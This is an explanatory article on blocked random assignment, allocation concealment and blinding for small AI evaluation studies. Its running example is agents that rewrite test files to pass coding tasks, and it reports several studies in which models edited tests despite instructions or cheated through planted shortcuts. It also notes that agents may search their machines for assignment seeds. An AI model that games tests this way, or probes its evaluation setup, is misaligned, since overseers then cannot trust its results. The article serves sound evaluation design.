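# Blocked random assignment and blinding in small AI evaluation studies

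## What randomised blocks and blinding are for

Random assignment and blinding help an experimenter who is comparing two versions of something tell whether the versions themselves made the difference. Random assignment uses a chance procedure to decide which version each trial gets. Blocking refines this: the experimenter first groups similar trials, then assigns versions at random within each group so that every version appears equally often in it. Blinding withholds the identity of the version from the people and systems that could influence the result. Agronomists and physicians developed most of these methods, and researchers who test AI models now need them too.

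In a small evaluation study, researchers run an AI system a few dozen times under two or more conditions to see whether the condition changes what the system does. A condition is one of the versions being compared, such as instructions with or without a given sentence. The system under test is the model together with the software, tools and instructions through which it acts. An agent is a model that can run commands and edit files over many steps. A trial is one run of the system under one condition, from a fresh start to a recorded outcome.

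Cost keeps many of these studies small. Running one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in model-provider fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), and *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars. Short tasks can be far cheaper. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether coding agents cheat when a task's tests contradict its specification, and their 600 main trials cost $14.23. But they had to write the 20 tasks themselves, and for another part of the project a doctoral student coded 141 answers by hand and resolved disagreements between two model judges. Long runs also limit the number of trials. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, includes a preliminary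 experiment in which a run could last five hours and each condition got three runs.

### A sentence about test files

A coding agent that is given a programming task and a file of tests to pass may either solve the task or rewrite the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, puts the agent in a directory where it can view, edit and run every file, including the testing script. An obvious countermeasure is to forbid this in the instructions. One of the wordings in *Countdown-Code* (2026) begins "Do not modify the test.py file".

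All seven models in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks were told not to edit the tests, but two of them edited the test file anyway: Qwen3.7-Plus in 18 of 120 trials and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9 of 120. Every trial included the instruction, so we can't tell from these counts how many edits it prevented. Prasad and colleagues compared results with and without a longer rule against invalid methods. Cheating fell from 60.2 to 54.0 percent of judgements overall with the rule, but DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often.

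A small study of the question might have 24 trials, 12 with the sentence and 12 without, in six blocks of four. Each block is one programming task run in one session, which is a single stretch of time on one machine. Within each block, two trials have the sentence and two do not, in random order. Every trial begins with clean files and an empty conversation, and its outcome is 1 if the agent edited a test file and 0 if it did not. The trial is the unit of randomisation, meaning that conditions are randomly assigned to individual trials. The schedule, fixed before the study, lists all the trials in order with the condition for each.

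### The effect that the study estimates

Write $Y_i(1)$ for the outcome that trial $i$ would have with the sentence and $Y_i(0)$ for the outcome it would have without. The causal effect of the sentence on that trial is the difference, $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. It is −1 if the sentence prevents an edit, 0 if it changes nothing and +1 if it somehow provokes one. Nobody can observe this difference, because a trial runs once, under one condition. (Running the task again is a new trial, at another moment and with other random draws inside the model.) What the study can aim at is the average over all 24:

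$$\tau = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24}\left[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right]$$

The estimate is the share of edits in the twelve trials with the sentence minus the share in the twelve without. Random assignment justifies this estimate. Each trial has a one-half chance of getting the sentence, so the twelve outcomes observed with it are a fair sample of all 24 values of $Y_i(1)$, and the other twelve are a fair sample of all 24 values of $Y_i(0)$. The estimate equals $\tau$ when averaged over every schedule that chance could have produced.

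A single block is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its four trials would end 1, 1, 0, 1 without the sentence and 0, 1, 0, 0 with it. The sentence prevents an edit in trials 1 and 4, so the average effect is −0.5. Chance can give the sentence to two trials out of four in six equally likely ways:

| Trials with the sentence | Share of edits with it | Share of edits without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
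| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The six differences average −0.5, the true effect, although four of the six differ from it. An operator who always ran the trials with the sentence before the others would get the top row and see no effect, both in this block and in every other block with the same pattern. The argument also assumes that one trial's condition does not alter another trial's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and each trial starts clean to prevent it.

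### Four ways to a false difference

Even if the sentence has no effect, results can differ between conditions because of chance, drift, leakage, or the expectations of the people who run and grade the trials.

Chance matters a great deal with agents because identical runs differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54 percent of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was noise between runs of the same configuration. For the test-file study, suppose the agent has a 50 percent chance of editing the tests in each trial, whatever its instructions say, and that trials are independent. The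 number of trials with edits will then differ by three or more between two groups of twelve in 31 percent of such studies, and by four or more in 15 percent.

With three runs per condition, chance can produce an apparent effect. In their preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues saw cheating in 2 of 3 runs, and in 0 of 3 after they added a line asking the agent to log its experiments. If the line did nothing and two of the six runs were going to cheat anyway, random assignment would put both in the group without the line one time in five, so the result was weak evidence that the line reduced cheating. A larger test found cheating in 35 of 63 runs without an added instruction and 40 of 71 with one. It was not a strict replication, since the tasks were different, both groups kept logs, and the new instruction asked the agent to judge the validity of each experiment.

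A study needs enough trials to keep chance from deciding the result. Their number should be fixed beforehand, because stopping when the gap looks good makes it easier to mistake a chance gap for a real one. The number needed can be large. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran pairings of a coding agent and a model 52 times each on one task. When they compared two agents using the same model on three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of possible draws. Telling two agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Twelve trials per condition can therefore reveal a large effect of the sentence but will usually miss an effect of six points.

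Drift is change over time in the model service, the hardware or the surrounding software that affects outcomes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 hosted model endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They had no ground truth, and none of the providers they asked confirmed a particular change. The rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so a one-day study would seldom encounter one, though the method flagged only large shifts. Over longer periods, a fixed version name offers little protection against drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one pinned model in June and August. At a low effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59 percent of replicates in June and in none in August.

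Faults and product changes have the same effect. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The software around the model can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which the company added on April 16 and withdrew on April 20 after linking it to a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Someone who ran the twelve trials without the test-file sentence on April 15 and the twelve with it on April 17 would have attributed any effect of Anthropic's instruction to the test-file sentence.

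With blocking, each session contains both conditions twice, so a shift between sessions affects both equally and cancels out in the comparison. If something shifts during a session, the random order keeps it from favouring either condition on average.

Researchers who run one condition after the other have to argue afterwards that drift did not cause the difference. Ozer and Nti added a sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, and compared the new trials with earlier ones. None of the 280 new trials involved cheating. Drift is a poor explanation because models from five vendors, which had cheated in 65 to 100 percent of their earlier trials, would all have had to change at the same time. A modest effect is harder to distinguish from drift. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a larger and a smaller model on consecutive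 days, they checked that scores held steady within the later set of runs and that an earlier, overlapping comparison gave a similar gain. They still could not exclude a change at the endpoint.

Leakage is information about the condition that reaches the system or a grader by a route other than the intended treatment. Agents list directories, so an agent that never received the sentence can still learn that someone cares about edits if its working folder is named "control_no_edit_rule_07". The remedy is to give each trial an opaque identifier that reveals neither its condition nor its position in the block.

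Earlier conversations, like names, can reveal a study's purpose to a model, so the clean start matters too. In a pilot through consumer chat services, Ozer and Nti used some accounts with memory of earlier conversations, and one model wrote, "Is this connecting to your reward hacking paper?" They left the memory condition out of the main study. They also tested models on both conditions in one conversation. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' discount rate, a measure of impatience for a reward, 2.8-fold in fresh conversations and 12.6-fold when it followed a calm first round of the same questions. Most of the larger increase seems to be a reaction to being asked twice.

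People's expectations can affect a study's results, and the best-documented cases come from medicine. *Allocation concealment and blinding* (Forder, Gebski and Keech, 2005) describes a trial of vitamin C against colds in which some volunteers recognised their treatment by its taste. The vitamin seemed to help among these volunteers but not among those who stayed blind. In a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, 23.7 percent of the aspirin group had stomach symptoms, as did 14.9 percent of the group on a matching placebo. Doctors who knew which patients were taking aspirin might have blamed it for all the stomach symptoms in that group.

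The test-file study seems less open to bias because a program can compare each test file with the original, but some trials still need a person's judgement. An agent may edit the file and then restore it, or leave it alone and change a setting so that the tests never run. A trial may also crash, and someone must decide whether to repeat it. This is common; Prasad and colleagues reran 69 of DeepSeek's jobs after service failures. A person who hopes the sentence works can decide each case honestly and still bias the total. The remedy is blinding, which means that whoever decides does not know the trial's condition.

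### Concealment before assignment, blinding after it

Allocation concealment hides the next assignment from whoever decides which trial comes next or whether it counts. Blinding hides the condition after assignment. Suppose the operator of the test-file study notices that the machine is running slowly. If she can see the next assignment, she may restart the machine before a trial with the sentence but not before one without it. Concealment prevents this selective restarting. Blinding applies later, for instance when a grader reads the transcript with the sentence removed.

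Forder and colleagues argue that researchers can conceal the allocation in every randomised clinical trial but cannot always use blinding, and that concealment probably does more to reduce bias. They add that knowing the sequence does no harm if every eligible patient enters in order of arrival. A script that runs the schedule from start to finish gives an AI study much the same protection, provided nobody who knows the conditions can later drop or repeat a trial. The agent under test cannot be fully blinded, because it has to read the sentence that serves as the treatment. At most, an experimenter can hide the fact that a comparison is going on.

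### Origins

Blinding is older than randomised blocks. In 1784 a French royal commission used blindfolds to test the claims of mesmerism. Randomised blocks came from farming. Ronald Fisher, who became the statistician at England's Rothamsted agricultural station in 1919, had to compare treatments on fields whose fertility varied from one end to the other. He grouped neighbouring plots into blocks and randomly assigned each treatment to a plot in every block. He described the method in a 1926 paper and in his book *The Design of Experiments* (1935). In medicine, Britain's Medical Research Council hid the allocation from doctors and patients in a wartime trial of patulin, a mould product, against the common cold, but alternated the treatments instead of assigning them at random. Its trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948, used both random assignment and blinding. Austin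 Bradford Hill drew the assignments from random numbers and put them in sealed envelopes, which the organisers opened only after a panel had accepted the patient. The specialists who read the X-rays did not know which treatment each patient had received, though the patients themselves did. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had bed rest alone.

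## Grouping trials into balanced blocks

Someone testing an AI agent first has to choose whether to assign conditions to trials, tasks, sessions, or single decisions inside a trial. They then have to decide which trials are alike enough to form a block, whereas Fisher could see which field plots lay side by side.

### The unit of randomisation

The trial is the natural unit of assignment in most AI studies, because an agent that starts clean has no memory of earlier attempts at a task. Every task can therefore be run under both conditions. If whole tasks were assigned to conditions instead, twelve with the test-file sentence and twelve without, the comparison would also reflect any difference in how tempting the two sets of tasks are. Assignment by task makes sense only when a task cannot exist in both versions.

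Sometimes the experimenter cannot assign a condition to each trial separately. An agent may carry a memory file from one trial to the next, or changing the condition may require restarting a model server that takes an hour to load. Each session then has to receive a single condition, and the session becomes the experimental unit, so six sessions of four trials are six units, not 24. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) illustrates the usual mistake with a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication, because the run is one unit observed a million times. Likewise, an agent that rewrites ten test files in one trial has supplied one outcome.

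Randomisation can also happen within a trial. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) borrowed a design called the micro-randomised trial. At each eligible decision, their software records the agent's proposed action and the history so far, intervenes with probability one-half, and then lets the agent continue. In one experiment, they used ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark that includes contradictory tests. The intervention was adversarial feedback after a failed submission, and the outcome was whether the agent made a prohibited edit to the tests. They estimated that the feedback made such edits more likely in particular states, including when the agent was close to finishing and the tests contradicted each other. These states would have been harder to identify if the feedback had been switched on or off for whole trials.

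The effect of one intervention depends on what happens at later decisions, so its definition has to include them. For a decision $t$ with history $h$, and a rule $\pi$ that governs all later decisions, Sawarni and colleagues define the effect as

$$b(h;\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y_t(1;\pi)-Y_t(0;\pi)\mid H_t=h\right]$$

$Y_t(1;\pi)$ is the final outcome if the experimenter intervenes at $t$, and $Y_t(0;\pi)$ is the final outcome otherwise. The value depends on whether $\pi$ keeps randomising or never intervenes again. The method allows one decision to affect later ones in the same trial but assumes that trials don't affect each other.

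An intervention can change how many decisions follow it, so researchers can't group decisions into balanced blocks in advance. All the decisions in a trial share one final outcome, so 200 decisions from 24 trials provide far fewer than 200 independent observations. The test-file study concerns a sentence that the agent reads once, at the start, so the trial is the right unit for that study.

### What coin flips risk

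The simplest way to assign conditions to trials is to toss a coin for each. With 24 trials, the probability of an exact 12–12 split is

$$\binom{24}{12}\Big/2^{24}\approx 0.16$$

and the probability of a split of 16–8 or worse is 0.15. A lopsided total costs less than one might expect. The standard error of the difference grows by only 6 percent when the split goes from 12–12 to 16–8.

Uneven splits within a task or a day are a bigger problem, and forcing a 12–12 total doesn't prevent them. Suppose the operator randomly distributes twelve trials with the sentence and twelve without across two days, with twelve trials each day. Each day gets exactly six of each in only 32 percent of shuffles. In 22 percent, the split within each day is 8–4 or worse, so any difference between the days affects the comparison between conditions.

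Drift can create a false effect when the trials are not balanced over time. Suppose the sentence has no effect, but the agent edits the tests in 80 percent of trials on the first day and 50 percent on the second because the provider changed something overnight. If all the trials without the sentence run on the first day and all those with it on the second, the sentence will seem to reduce test editing by an expected 30 points. If a shuffle instead puts eight of the twelve trials with the sentence on the first day, their expected rate is 70 percent, against 60 percent for the trials without it, and the sentence seems to increase test editing.

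With six blocks of four, three on each day, every block holds two trials of each condition. Both conditions then have an expected rate of 65 percent, so the false effect disappears. This works because the change falls exactly between two blocks.

A change in the middle of a block can distort the result slightly. Say the drop from 80 to 50 percent comes after the second trial of the fourth block. Of the six possible orders in that block, one puts both trials with the sentence before the drop, and one puts both after it. These two orders shift the block's difference by 30 points in opposite directions. The other four put one trial of each condition on either side of the drop, so they don't shift the difference. Because the block is one of six, the error in the overall result is 5 points in either direction with probability one-third, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero over the possible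 orders.

That last property depends on drawing the order at random. If an operator always alternates, starting with the sentence, the sentence comes first in all six blocks. If the first trial after a restart has to download packages that are then stored for later trials, every block has the same bias.

### What to block on

A good blocking variable affects the outcome and is hard to hold constant. If a variable is easy to hold constant, doing so is simpler than blocking on it. Task is usually the first candidate, since agents edit the tests far more often on some tasks than on others. Time is next, because a remote model service can change without the experimenter knowing.

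Anthropic described how this can happen in its September 2025 postmortem, which traced one of three faults to a routing error that sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. The error began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8 percent of requests. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent. The share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. Running the two conditions on different platforms would therefore have been as risky as running them in different weeks.

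Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to reach the same wrong server. An agent makes many linked requests in a trial, so this fault would probably have affected some trials from start to finish and others in the same hour not at all. Blocking by time can't remove this fault's effect. Random assignment makes the fault equally likely to affect either condition, but only more trials can reduce the imbalance that remains by chance.

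An experimenter shouldn't count on noticing when a model's performance degrades. Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Drift in the agent software can affect some studies and not others. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium, which would have affected any study that left the setting alone. It reversed the decision on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug made the software discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. This would have affected only trials that stalled that long, for instance while waiting for a service limit to reset. An experimenter can guard against much of this by setting the effort explicitly and using the same software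 version throughout. If the version has to change partway through, the change should come between blocks.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew similar complaints. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found no conclusive large fault. The team believed the cause was a combination of smaller concrete issues and shifts in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features. All of these are the companies' own accounts of problems that users had noticed, and smaller changes may never be reported.

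The experimenter's own machines can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line, under six different resource limits. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. As the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but success changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 because agents could use methods that need more resources, such as installing large packages. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

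A test run on a laptop isn't equivalent to one run on a large server, even with the same model. If a study needs both, all the trials in a block should run on one or the other. Using a single type of machine with one fixed limit is better still.

Anthropic also noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day but didn't measure the effect. It suspected that response times were varying with traffic. Slow responses can make an agent run out of time, so this is compatible with the company's earlier statement in the postmortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand or time of day. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to run at several times and on several days. A blocked study can do this by spreading the blocks over the week while keeping each block within one short stretch.

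The test-file study blocks on task and session together. If the third block gives strange results, nobody can tell whether the task or the session was responsible. Comparing the conditions doesn't require knowing this, because both were tested on the same task in the same session.

### Block size and running order

With two conditions in equal numbers, a block must have an even number of trials. Pairs give the closest match in time, but if one trial crashes, the other has nothing to be compared with. Anyone who sees the first condition in a pair also knows the second. Longer blocks reduce this problem but don't remove it, and they take more time, so more can change during each block. A block of four 20-minute trials takes 80 minutes, which is reasonable. If a trial takes five hours, as some did in the experiments of Prasad and colleagues, a block of four takes 20 hours, and pairs are the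 better choice.

The trials of a block should run one after another, and the block should finish before the next begins. If each condition has its own queue of jobs and the sentence makes trials shorter, the queue with the sentence will get ahead. By evening the two conditions will be on different tasks, so the same task will run at a different hour in each condition.

Starting all four trials at once removes differences in timing, but the trials then compete for memory and the provider's request limits. A resource-intensive trial under one condition can slow a trial under the other, a problem known as interference. Anthropic lists the number of simultaneous runs among the settings that can influence a score. Each parallel trial therefore needs a fixed share of the machine, and the request limits must be high enough that no trial has to wait for another.

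### How much precision blocking gains

Blocking also makes the estimate more precise, by an amount that depends on how similar the trials in a block are. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the outcome from trial to trial, and let $r$ be the correlation between two trials in the same block, leaving aside any effect of the condition. In a block of two, the difference between the trial with the sentence and the trial without has variance

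$$s^2+s^2-2rs^2=2s^2(1-r)$$

With $n$ independent pairs, and therefore $n$ trials per condition, the average difference has variance

$$\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}$$

Blocks of four give the same result. The mean of two trials in one condition has variance $s^2(1+r)/2$, and the two condition means have covariance $rs^2$. The difference between them therefore has variance $s^2(1-r)$, and the estimate averages this difference over $n/2$ blocks.

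For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time, $s^2$ is 0.25. Take $r=0.4$ and $n=12$. A correlation of 0.4 is what one would see if the agent edited the tests about 82 percent of the time on three of the six tasks and 18 percent on the other three. The standard error of the difference then depends on how the trials get their conditions:

| How conditions reach the 24 trials | Variance of the difference | Standard error |
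|---|---|---|
| Two of each within every block of four | $2s^2(1-r)/n$ | 0.16 |
| Twelve of each, ignoring the blocks | about $2s^2/n$ | 0.20 |
| One condition for each whole block | $2s^2(1+3r)/n$ | 0.30 |

Without blocking, a standard error of 0.16 would require 20 trials per condition, so the 24 blocked trials give about the same precision as 40 unblocked ones. The bottom row shows how much precision is lost by assigning whole sessions to a single condition. Similarity within a session helps when both conditions share it, but here it reduces precision because each extra trial repeats much of the information from the others.

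Blocking doesn't improve precision when $r$ is zero, for instance when six nearly identical tasks run on one quiet afternoon. It can't reduce the noise between identical runs that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured. It can reduce precision if $r$ is negative, as might happen when trials in a block compete for one scarce resource, so that one trial's success makes another's failure more likely. Estimating the differences between blocks also widens the 95 percent confidence interval slightly, whatever the value of $r$. By the usual $t$-based calculation, the increase is about 2 percent with six blocks of four and 6 percent with twelve pairs.

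In the drift example, where the rate is 80 percent on one day and 50 percent on the next, $r$ is only about 0.10, so blocking by day would shrink the standard error by just 5 percent. Blocking by time mainly helps avoid a badly unbalanced schedule. Most of the gain in precision will usually come from blocking by task, and getting that gain also requires an analysis that uses the blocks.

A small standard error can mislead when the agent always or never cheats on the chosen tasks. If the agent never edits the tests on a task under either condition, that block's difference is always zero. A study made up only of such tasks would have a standard error of zero but show no difference between conditions. A few pilot trials help to pick tasks on which the agent cheats only some of the time.

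### How recent studies blocked

Blocking is hardest when people take part, because someone who has already attempted a task can't come to it fresh. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* when they measured how much an agent helps researchers rerun the code behind published papers. The study accompanied their work on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for that kind of task. Five evaluators made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, half of them with the agent and half without.

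Both papers and people differ in ways that affect how long the work takes, so the design blocked on both. Each evaluator worked on ten papers, five in each condition, and never on the same paper twice. Two or three evaluators attempted each paper, with at least one attempt in each condition. Ten papers therefore had three attempts and a split of two to one. That is less tidy than a balanced block, but the analysis could allow for it. It used a regression with a separate term for each paper and each evaluator:

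$$\log(\text{duration}_i)=\alpha+\beta\,\text{AI}_i+\gamma_p+\delta_r+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\gamma_p$ accounts for differences between papers, $\delta_r$ accounts for differences between evaluators, and $\beta$ is the effect of the agent. Evaluators did the tasks in random order so that practice would not favour either condition, and they began each attempt on a fresh or fully reset machine.

Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The uncertainty is larger than it would be for 50 independent attempts, because attempts by the same evaluator resemble each other. Nadgir and colleagues accounted for this, which left only 3.7 effective degrees of freedom. The 95 percent interval works out to roughly 1.6 to 2.8, which is clearly above 1, but there is a limit to how much additional attempts by the same five people would have narrowed it.

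A fully automated study can have a cleaner structure. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, tested whether a model overstates the novelty of a research proposal less often after reading an earlier paper that established the idea. Their third experiment used 30 research briefs, three model families and two repeats, giving 180 blocks. Each block contained one trial for each of three conditions: the earlier paper, a paper on the same topic that didn't establish the idea, or neutral filler. They randomised the order of the calls within each block.

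They also controlled for the document's position in the model's input. For each brief, they drew a position at random and used it for all conditions and models, so position could not differ between the conditions they compared.

The decisive paper made no clear difference to the overall score for unsupported novelty. The estimated reduction was −0.13 (a slight increase), with a 95 percent interval from −0.74 to 0.47. Du and colleagues averaged the six comparisons for each brief and analyzed the 30 averages. Treating the 180 blocks as independent would have ignored the likely similarity between blocks built on the same brief. When they pooled three experiments that shared some briefs, they also grouped the observations by brief, counting 71 distinct briefs among 90 observations.

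### Crashed trials and incomplete blocks

Crashes can undo a balanced design, because a condition may affect which trials finish. Suppose the test-file sentence has no effect on cheating, and the agent would edit the tests in 6 of 12 trials with or without it. But the sentence also makes the agent run the tests more often, and three of the trials with the sentence run out of memory and crash. If the agent was struggling in those three trials and would have edited the tests, dropping them leaves 3 edits in 9 trials with the sentence, compared with 6 in 12 without it. The sentence then appears to reduce cheating by 17 percentage points.

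Crashes seem to affect some kinds of trials more than others. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench under the strictest limits, most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway, so leaving them out would have raised the success rate. In the CORE-Bench study, five of the 25 attempts without the agent reached the three-hour limit, and none of the 25 with the agent did. Nadgir and colleagues counted those five as taking three hours, which understates the agent's advantage but preserves most of it. Deleting them would have removed some of the slowest attempts from only the group without the agent.

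The experimenter should write the rules for such cases before the first trial:

1. Separate faults of the service from failures of the agent. A refused connection or a lost machine is a fault. Running out of time or memory because of what the agent did is an outcome, and the trial counts. If nobody can tell which it was, the trial counts too.
2. Repeat a faulted trial under the same condition, in the same block, from a clean start, and set a maximum number of repeats. Take the first completed run, whatever it shows.
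3. If a block can't finish within its session, repeat the whole block later in a newly drawn order. If that is impossible, leave the whole block out of the main analysis. Don't borrow a trial from another day to fill the gap.
4. Log every attempt and report the number of faults under each condition. A large imbalance suggests that the "faults" have something to do with the treatment.
5. Repeat the analysis with each missing outcome set first to 0 and then to 1. In a study with twelve trials per condition, one missing outcome can move a condition's rate by about 8 points.

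Du and colleagues followed much the same policy. A retry kept the identity of the call it replaced, a successful call to another model could not fill a gap, and a timeout counted as a failed generation, not as a low score. Retries were common. In a later stage, which produced 1,080 results, the team logged 273 failed attempts. However, one proposal written with the decisive paper yielded no claims to score, so it received a zero, the best possible value. One case among 180 hardly matters to an average, but in a group of twelve, a single empty output scored as perfect behaviour would shift the result as much as a genuine success.

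## Drawing the assignment from a recorded seed

After forming the blocks, an experimenter usually uses a pseudo-random generator to choose which two of the four trials in each block get the test-file sentence. The generator is a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that behave as if they were random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so anyone with the seed and the code can easily check the assignment by rebuilding the schedule. Using a seed also creates risks, because the researcher can choose it and other people may find it.

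### From blocks to a schedule

For the test-file study, with six tasks and four trials per task, the whole procedure fits in a dozen lines:

```
rng = generator(assignment_seed)
for block in blocks:                    # six blocks, one task each
    labels = [WITH, WITH, WITHOUT, WITHOUT]
    for i from 4 down to 2:             # Fisher-Yates shuffle
        j = rng.whole_number(1, i)      # each value equally likely
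        swap labels[i] and labels[j]
    block.labels = labels
shuffle(blocks, rng)                    # which task runs in which session
write the schedule, one line per trial
publish SHA256(salt + schedule)
run the lines from first to last
```

The inner loop is the Fisher–Yates shuffle. It picks one of the four labels for the last place, one of the remaining three for the third place, and one of the remaining two for the second. That gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 equally likely paths. Two labels of each kind can be arranged in six ways, and exactly four paths lead to each arrangement, so all six are equally likely. A common mistake is to let `j` range over all four places at every step. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths, and because 64 isn't divisible by 6, some arrangements come up more often than others.

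Suppose the generator returns 2, 3 and 1 for one block. The first draw swaps the fourth label with the second, the next leaves the third where it is, and the last swaps the second with the first. If the block shuffle then puts this task third, its lines in the schedule look like this:

| Place in schedule | Trial identifier | Task | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | t-k3vq | Date parser | Without the sentence |
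| 10 | t-9wzm | Date parser | With the sentence |
| 11 | t-f7hd | Date parser | Without the sentence |
| 12 | t-b2xn | Date parser | With the sentence |

Shuffling the blocks isn't necessary for a fair comparison within each block. It stops the operator from deciding which task gets the quietest hour.

The SHA-256 hash function turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. A researcher who publishes the schedule's hash before the first trial can release the schedule afterwards, and readers can confirm that it is the same file. They can also rerun the code with the seed and compare the schedule with the log of what ran, which will reveal any swapped or missing trials.

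A random assignment can be regenerated only if someone saved the seed. *Blocked Randomization with Randomly Selected Block Sizes* (Efird, 2010) includes a short program for clinical trials. If the seed is zero, the program uses the computer's clock and produces a different schedule on every run, whereas a given positive whole number produces the same schedule each time. The researcher should keep the seed, the schedule file, and the software version, because an update to the generator can change the schedule a seed produces.

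### What a recorded seed leaves open

A recorded seed shows how a schedule was generated, but it doesn't prove that the researcher used the first schedule she drew. Suppose the first trial after each restart tends to go badly, and she wants those trials to have the sentence. A random schedule puts the sentence first in all six blocks one time in 64. If she tries seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on, she will find such a schedule after about 64 attempts on average, which takes less than a second of computing. The seed she then records reproduces the schedule and looks no more suspicious than any other number.

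People also redraw with good intentions. Berger (2016), in *Risk of selection bias in randomized trials*, argues that any clinical researcher would redraw a random sequence that assigned every patient to the same treatment. But if the researchers never recorded which sequences they would have rejected, their procedure and its statistical properties are unknown. An experimenter who can't accept certain schedules should exclude them in the code before drawing. The analysis can then count only the schedules that the code could have produced.

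The seed also needs to stay secret, because anyone who has it and the code can work out every assignment, past and future. An agent with a command line may search the machine it runs on, so the seed, the schedule and the code that generates the schedule should be kept on a separate machine that launches the trials. That machine should copy only the current trial's files to the agent's machine. A short seed such as 42 is a poor choice even if it is well hidden, because someone who has the code can try all the short seeds.

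The published hash can reveal the schedule in the same way. Six blocks of four allow 6⁶ = 46,656 assignments, and the six blocks can run in 720 orders, which makes about 33.6 million schedules. A laptop can hash all of them within minutes and find the one that matches. The salt in the last lines of the procedure prevents this. It is a long random string that the researcher adds before hashing and reveals only at the end.

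A study also needs random numbers for other purposes. It has to generate trial identifiers, and some model services accept a seed for the model's own choice of words. Each of these should have a separate seed. Otherwise a small change to the code, such as drawing one more identifier, shifts every later number and the schedule no longer comes out the same. And an operator who needs the identifier seed would be able to compute the assignment from it. A simple method is to keep one long secret and hash it together with a different word for each purpose:

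$$\text{seed}_{\text{purpose}}=\text{SHA-256}(\text{secret}\,\|\,\text{purpose})$$

where $\|$ means that one string follows the other. Knowing one of the resulting seeds doesn't help anyone find the secret or the other seeds.

### Committing before the draw

Researchers can rule out seed-shopping by fixing everything else first and then taking the seed from a source they can't control, such as a public randomness beacon. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) traces the idea to the computer scientist Michael Rabin and defines a beacon as a public service that publishes signed, timestamped random numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that issues a new number, called a pulse, every minute.

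The researcher publishes her plan, her code and the number of a future pulse, then feeds the pulse to the code when it appears. *Where quantum and quantum-like methods earn their place in behavioural-trial analysis* (2026) recommends this for clinical trials of behavioural treatments because anyone can later fetch the pulse and confirm that nobody, including the research team, chose the assignment to favour a hypothesis. It rates the barrier to adoption as essentially zero for a team with internet access. At least one AI study has used this method. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) registered in advance the times of the NIST pulses from which its allocation would come.

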